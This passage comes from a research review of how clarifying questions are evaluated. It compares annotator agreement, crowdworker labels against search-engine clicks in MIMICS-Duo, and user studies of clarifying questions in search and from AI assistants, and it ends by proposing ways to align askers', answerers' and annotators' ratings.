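How much annotators judge at once can also affect agreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how physicians rate answers to patients' questions, found that rating each sentence separately improved agreement on whether the answer was correct, while rating the whole answer improved agreement on whether it was relevant. This makes sense because a fact can be checked by itself, but a sentence may seem irrelevant until the annotator has read the rest. The same may be true of clarification panes, where an annotator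 can check the grammar of a single candidate answer but has to see all of them to judge coverage.

Annotators may also agree more when the criterion is narrower. In MIMICS-Duo, mean agreement was highest for the aspects, at 76.6%, compared with 74.4% for overall quality. But the difference is small, and one of the aspects is whether a pane is understandable, which people rarely disagree about.

Researchers can publish all the labels instead of trying to remove disagreement. A question rated 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 may be excellent for some people and useless for others, while one rated 3 by all five annotators is probably decent for everybody. A majority vote or an average hides this difference. An assistant that knows something about its user could ask the first question only when it suits that user. But measuring the spread of ratings takes many labels. If a question has only two ratings, a 4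 and a 1, people may disagree about its usefulness, or one annotator may have misread it.

### Are labels useless when annotators disagree?

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is Overrated*, argue that low agreement alone isn't reason to reject a set of ratings. They reviewed ten years of human evaluations of machine-written text and found that most fell short of the usual standards for agreement. In their view, much of the disagreement comes from real differences in how people use and understand language, which no instructions can remove. They recommend reporting correlation alongside agreement.

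Suppose one annotator gives five clarifying questions 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and another gives them 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. They never give a question the same score, but their scores correlate perfectly and rank the questions in the same order. If researchers insisted on high agreement, they would have to throw these ratings away. They might also be tempted to stop asking about usefulness and ask only about grammar, which people agree about.

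But two annotators' scores can correlate well even when they disagree about which questions are useful. With Rao and Daumé's cutoff, the first annotator considers four of the five questions useful and the second only two, so a paper could report that 80% or 40% of the questions are useful, depending on which annotator rated them. Correlation also can't be used when annotators pick one question from a list instead of scoring each one. Some disagreements may come from poor instructions rather than human variability. If annotators disagree because nobody told them who Terry is, better instructions would help.

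Whether low agreement matters also depends on what the labels are for. Random errors do limited harm when researchers compare averages. If one system's questions are really useful 90% of the time and another's 70%, and annotators mislabel one question in ten at random, the systems will score 82% and 66%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order stays the same, and collecting more labels will make the difference clearer. Errors that favor one system are much worse. If annotators like long questions and one system asks longer ones, the worse system may score higher, however many labels the researchers collect. Annotators who share this bias may also agree very well.

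Low agreement is a more serious problem for anyone who needs the right label for a particular question, either to train a system or to check its choice. Rao and Daumé III's labels for the best question contain some information, because their system, a small network from 2018, matched at least one expert on 27.7% of the posts, well above chance. The system must therefore have matched an average expert on between 14% and 26% of the posts, while the two experts matched each other on only about 25%. If the true figure is near the top of that range, the system agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. That would not make it as good as an expert, because even a helper who asked an excellent question on every post could score poorly on this test if both experts had chosen other questions that were just as good.

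## When asker, answerer and outside annotator value different questions

Outside annotators can agree with one another and still prefer a question that neither Parker nor Terry would choose, because the asker, the answerer and the outside annotator want different things from a question.

A question is valuable to the asker if the answer would improve what the asker does next. The answerer wants the original problem solved, so the question's value to them is how much it improves the result, judged by what they really wanted, minus the effort of replying. The outside annotator neither benefits from the answer nor has to give it, so their rating can only be a guess at one of these two values.

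Suppose Terry is setting environment variables only because a guide said this would make a certain program run. Parker, who is trying to help, wants to see the startup file where Terry set them, since a typo there would explain the problem. Terry would have to find a hidden file and remove any passwords before posting it. Terry would prefer the question "What are you trying to run?", because the program may not need the variables at all. An outside annotator who sees only a post about environment variables may find that question too general and choose one about the Ubuntu version, which sounds relevant and is easy to answer.

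The asker, the answerer and the outside annotator would all reject the question about the wifi card, so their disagreement matters most when choosing between decent questions. A similar disagreement appears in the Amazon ratings, where crowdworkers thought many real shoppers' questions were useful only to the person asking.

### What annotators liked and what searchers clicked

In web search, researchers can compare outside annotators with answerers on a large scale, because a searcher answers a clarification pane by clicking on it. MIMICS-Duo has crowdworkers' labels and Bing's engagement levels for the same 1,034 panes. Tavakoli and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two.

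| Label or property of the pane | Correlation with engagement level |
|---|---|
| Star rating, panes side by side | −0.001 |
| Overall quality, one pane at a time | −0.032 |
| Coverage | −0.061 |
| Diversity | −0.029 |
| Understandability | 0.034 |
| Order of the answers | 0.003 |
| Number of candidate answers | −0.079 |

The workers' labels correlated with one another (for instance, 0.225 between star ratings and overall quality), so they weren't just noise. Workers gave more stars to panes with more candidate answers (0.262), while searchers clicked on those panes slightly less.

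These correlations pool panes from 306 queries, and some queries may attract clicks whichever pane Bing shows. Comparing panes for the same query is fairer, so Tavakoli and colleagues checked how often the pane with the most stars for a query also had the highest engagement level. It did for 38.2% of the queries, compared with 33.2% for a randomly picked pane. The random figure varied by about 2.6 points from run to run, so the advantage is suggestive but could be luck.

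Many panes tied for the highest label, and the researchers broke those ties at random. When they removed the affected queries, the star ratings still picked the most-clicked pane 38.2% of the time, against 30.9% for a random pick. The quality labels, which workers gave to one pane at a time, did worse than random, at 27.3% against 30.6%. But that test had only 139 queries left, so the shortfall was four or five queries, which is well within chance. The result suggests that the quality labels are unrelated to clicks, not that they are negatively related. Tavakoli and colleagues think the star ratings did better because workers could compare all the panes for a query.

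Among the labels for single panes, understandability matched clicks best. The pane rated most understandable was also the most clicked 37.6% of the time, compared with 30.7% for a random pick. This is a little surprising, since workers found nearly all the panes understandable. Labels for individual candidate answers did no better than those for whole panes. The best-rated answer was the most clicked in 33.8% of cases, compared with at least 28% for a random pick, since panes had an average of 3.6 answers.

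In the original MIMICS data, Zamani and colleagues found that panes for longer queries got more clicks but lower quality labels. Longer queries are often full questions, and people who type full questions may be more willing to interact with a search engine. If so, engagement partly reflects who is searching, not just the quality of the pane.

### A more hopeful result, and a problem with it

Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification*, returned to the same 306 queries and reached a different conclusion. They report that every label they tested was much better than chance at identifying the most-clicked pane, and that coverage and overall quality did best.

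| Label | Picked the most-clicked pane | NDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.9% | 0.448 |
| Overall quality | 56.2% | 0.433 |
| Star rating | 55.9% | 0.459 |
| Diversity | 52.3% | 0.454 |
| Order of the answers | 48.4% | 0.412 |
| Random pick | 30.7% | 0.403 |

No label was significantly better than chance at putting all the panes for a query in the right order. The researchers conclude that annotators can help find the most engaging pane but not rank the others.

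However, the two columns of figures are inconsistent. A label's NDCG@1 for a query is 1 if its top pane is the most-clicked one, with partial credit if its top pane got fewer clicks. The average therefore can't be lower than the share of queries for which the label's top pane is the most-clicked one. If that share were 56.9% for coverage, its NDCG@1 would be at least 0.569, but it is 0.448. Every label in the table has the same inconsistency, though the random pick does not.

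The most likely explanation is how the researchers counted ties. If two of three panes share the highest label, and the researchers count a success whenever the most-clicked pane is one of the two, even meaningless labels succeed two times out of three. A random ranking has no ties, so its score isn't raised in this way. On NDCG@1, the labels are only slightly better than random, and the difference isn't statistically significant. This is close to the 2022 result, where star ratings identified the right pane for 38.2% of the queries.

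GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete language model, shows the same pattern. When it predicted engagement levels without seeing the workers' labels, it reportedly picked the most-clicked pane 58.7% of the time, but its NDCG@1 was 0.346, below random.

The correlation between overall quality and engagement level also changes, from −0.032 in the earlier paper to 0.304 in the follow-up for the same panes, and ties can't explain this. The cause is unclear, and somebody would have to recalculate both correlations from the published data to settle it.

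The follow-up also tested whether labels match clicks better when the click data is more reliable. This was worth testing because Bing had shown some panes as few as ten times. If one pane appeals to 10% of searchers and another to 5%, and each appears ten times, the better pane gets more clicks only 48% of the time. They tie 35% of the time, and the worse pane gets more clicks the other 17%.

When Tavakoli and colleagues kept only the panes that Bing had shown most often, choosing the pane by overall quality identified the most-clicked one 72.9% of the time, up from 56.2%. They take this as evidence that labels and clicks correspond more closely when the clicks are reliable. But choosing at random also improved, from 30.7% to 42.9%. Overall quality's lead over random choice grew from 25.5 to 30 points, while coverage's lead shrank from 26.2 to 22.8 and the star ratings' lead from 25.2 to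 18.5. Only 70 queries were left, so none of these changes is strong evidence.

Whatever the right figures are, they provide little evidence about clarifying questions themselves, because more than 95% of the panes in MIMICS-Duo carry the same general line, "Select one to refine your search".

### Why a click is not usefulness either

Tavakoli and colleagues examined two queries for which labels and clicks did not match. One was "yucca", which can mean a plant or a mountain in Nevada. The pane that searchers clicked most offered "yucca valley", "yucca mountain" and three other places. The least-clicked pane offered the plant's benefits, its nutrition facts, yucca powder and yucca for sale. Workers had read eight search results, all about the plant, and gave the plant pane 5 out of 5 for quality and the places pane 4.

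The other query was "why is my printer offline". Searchers preferred a pane that asked whether the printer was an HP or a Dell (engagement level 8) to one that asked for the version of Windows (level 0). Workers gave the Windows pane 5 for quality and the brand pane 3. The search results the workers had read were again all about Windows.

In both cases, the workers probably used the search results to work out what the searcher wanted. Someone who wanted the plant could already see pages about it and had little reason to click on anything, so the clicks may have come mainly from people who hadn't found what they needed in the results. If this happens often, annotators will favor panes that repeat what the search engine has found, while the people who most need a clarifying question want something else. The two examples can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose them for the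 disagreement. The difference in clicks for "yucca" was also small, at level 3 against level 1.

The printer example may also have a simpler explanation. The brand is printed on the machine, but many people don't know which version of Windows they have. An annotator who isn't standing next to the printer can easily overlook this difference.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of usefulness too, so they don't prove the annotators wrong. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied clicks in a major search engine and found that they were biased by an answer's position and presentation, even though reading the whole pane takes little effort. Habit and curiosity probably matter too. Some people never click on a box above the results, and others may click on "yucca canyon" just to find out what it is.

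Searchers also click before seeing the resulting page, so a click is a guess about usefulness, much like an annotator's rating. A pane can also help without getting a click, for example by prompting someone to type "yucca mountain" into the search box. In one part of MIMICS, only about 17% of query-pane pairs got any clicks, and the others were probably not all useless.

A mismatch between annotators' labels and searchers' clicks doesn't show which is wrong, because neither records whether the searcher found what they were looking for. To learn that, researchers have to follow people as they answer the questions and then use the search results.

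### Good and bad questions during a search

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search for information on an imitation of Bing and bookmark the relevant pages. Participants could choose from four tasks, such as gathering information for a vacation in Bellevue, Washington. One group saw no clarifying questions, while the other saw a new one after each search and could click on an answer or type another query instead. The table gives an example for each level of question quality, with click rates calculated from the paper's totals.

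| Quality | Example | Times shown | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" | 297 | 26% |
| Medium | "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" | 224 | 66% |
| High | "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" | 239 | 63% |

Here, people mostly ignored questions that had nothing to do with their task, but they clicked on medium-quality questions as often as on high-quality ones. Clicks may therefore be good enough to detect a bad question, but may not help much in choosing between two acceptable ones.

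The next table shows how people rated their sessions and how they performed. A bookmark is "correct" if it was actually relevant to the task.

| Questions in the session | Satisfaction (1–5) | Rated helpful | Correct bookmarks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 s |
| Low, later another low | 2.97 | 48% | 2.61 | 121 s |
| Low, later a high | 3.04 | 56% | 2.64 | 120 s |
| High, later a low | 3.28 | 64% | 2.49 | 115 s |
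| High, later another high | 3.33 | 65% | 2.82 | 123 s |

Zou and colleagues conclude that low-quality questions lower satisfaction and that a later good question partly restores it. The averages are consistent with this, but the differences are small compared with the spread of individual ratings (a standard deviation of about 1.2), and a session with several questions can count in more than one row. People who saw at least two high-quality questions were, on average, exactly as satisfied as people who saw none.

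The performance results are even harder to interpret. People who saw questions found more relevant pages, but they also searched for almost twice as long. Someone who saw two questions must have searched at least twice, whereas people without questions averaged 1.83 searches, so the rows with questions leave out the shortest sessions. People without questions found about 1.7 relevant pages per minute, compared with about 1.4 for those who saw two high-quality questions.

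The fairer comparison is between different ways of showing questions. Zou and colleagues report that people performed better, were more satisfied and took less time when they saw only the high-quality questions than when they saw a question after every search. They also summarize an earlier, larger experiment in which a good question improved performance and satisfaction.

Two experts wrote the questions and graded their quality, people in a pilot study graded them independently, and the researchers removed every question on which the two groups disagreed. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how bad questions affect people. But without those questions, the experiment can't show whether the judgment of outsiders (the experts) or answerers (the pilot users) better predicts satisfaction when the two conflict.

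### Feeling understood and getting a better response

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of clarifying questions from an AI assistant. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. The assistant asked half of them two questions before responding, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and responded to the rest straight away.

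Each response had three paragraphs, one for each part of the decision. The researchers had prepared them in advance, in versions that suited different preferences. Two of the three responses each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by installing the lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect.

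| | Without questions | With questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant understood what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | .020 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | .043 |
| Response was useful (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | .15 |
| Needed to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | .009 |
| Time spent reading the response | 81 s | 55 s | .003 |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% | .039 |
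| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% | .034 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they did not rate the responses significantly more useful. They rated the first question 7.7 and the second 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering was an effort. If the researchers had asked only the answerers about the questions, they would have reported a clear success.

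Usefulness may have differed between the groups even though the difference wasn't significant. With 90 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, and 0.5 is as large as the difference in feeling understood. The wording of the item may also have hidden a benefit, because people rated whether the response gave "useful information for deciding on a final plan", and a response can be informative even if it recommends the wrong installation option.

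The responses did fit people's wishes better after questions. The decision had three parts, each with two options. The assistant picked all three at random when it asked no questions, but followed the person's choice on two of them when it did ask. If everyone had a definite preference on each part, the average response would have matched 1.5 of the three preferences without questions and 2.5 with them. People who had answered questions also asked for changes for reasons of taste less often (after 11% of responses, compared with 19%).

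Answerers also checked less, which casts doubt on their judgment. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed response when the flaw was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also rated responses with flaws in the parts they had been asked about as slightly more useful, by 0.28 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or that people may look less closely at a paragraph that follows their own choice. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

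In real use, a clarifying question might therefore make a response fit better and still leave someone worse off, if it stops them from noticing a serious mistake. How often this happens depends on how many mistakes the assistant makes. Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment contained a mistake, which is useful for studying how people check responses but doesn't show how common mistakes usually are.

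The participants were only partly answerers. They chose between options according to their own taste, but the researchers had written the request and its requirements, and nobody would have to use the lock afterwards. People may check more carefully when the lock is for their own door.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is to have the person who made the request rate the question, because the requester knows what the problem is and how much trouble it was to reply. A forum poster's decision to reply is a crude version of this rating that takes no extra effort. A proper rating has to come from the requester at the right moment, and requesters can easily rate only the questions that somebody asked. Reading ten candidate questions to compare them could take more effort than answering the best one.

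People who agree to rate questions may be more patient than those who don't. *Is That Clear?* suggests that answerers may approve of a question because it made them feel understood. Researchers should therefore ask about the question and the final result separately, and check the result themselves where they can.

The answerer can be wrong about facts as well. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, people looking for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful. But 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were supposed to find. If the errors were independent, someone who answered 11 questions would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one wrong, even at the lower rate. Someone who answers wrongly may then blame a good question for a bad result.

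Another remedy is to give outside annotators a written description of what the answerer wants. Qulac gives such descriptions to the workers who write answers, and the same descriptions could go to people who rate questions. With a line such as "wants to visit Yucca Mountain", an annotator would not have to rely on search results about the plant. The main drawback is the work of writing the descriptions, and someone also has to decide which needs are realistic.

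A description of the searcher's need can also tell annotators too much. If they know that the searcher means the mountain, "Do you mean the plant or the place?" may look pointless, although the search engine doesn't know the answer. The instructions have to say that the search engine can't see the description. Annotators should also judge the question for several different needs, so that its rating doesn't depend on which need they happened to be given.

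The researchers then have to decide how much each need counts. Ideally, they would weight each need by the number of people whom the search results don't already satisfy, though this is difficult to estimate. If they counted everyone who has the need, and most people who type "yucca" want the plant and find it at once, the weighting would favor a pane that hardly anyone needs. Descriptions of a person introduce a different bias, because an annotator who reads that Terry is a beginner may assume that Terry can't find a version number, even if a real beginner could.

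Researchers can also supply the missing context as follow-up questions with answers. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this for people and models judging AI responses to vague requests. The added context might include how much the asker already knew about the subject. It changed some of the conclusions about which of two models was better and led evaluators to rely less on surface features such as style.

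This costs little, because a language model can write the follow-ups. But the answers then reflect a typical person as the model portrays one, and they cover only the follow-ups it generated. The method also needs to be adapted for clarifying questions, with a context that describes Terry's aim and experience but leaves out the answer to the question under review. If annotators already know from the context that Terry has Ubuntu 14.04, they will conclude that question (a) asks for nothing new.

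Finally, researchers can collect ratings from both people in the same exchange. Parker would say whether the answer changed the advice, and Terry would say whether the question was worth the trouble and whether the advice worked. When the asker is an AI assistant, researchers can replace Parker's rating by running the assistant with and without the answer and comparing the results. Collecting both ratings takes more time and money than collecting one, and both people have a stake in the exchange. Parker may defend a question that turned out to be useless, and Terry may be polite to someone who helped for free.

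The asker's and answerer's ratings should stay separate, because averaging them hides the most useful cases, where the two disagree. If Parker rates the request for the startup file 5 and Terry rates it 1, the average of 3 makes it look mediocre. The separate scores suggest that Parker needs the information but should make the question easier to answer, perhaps by requesting only the lines that set the variables.
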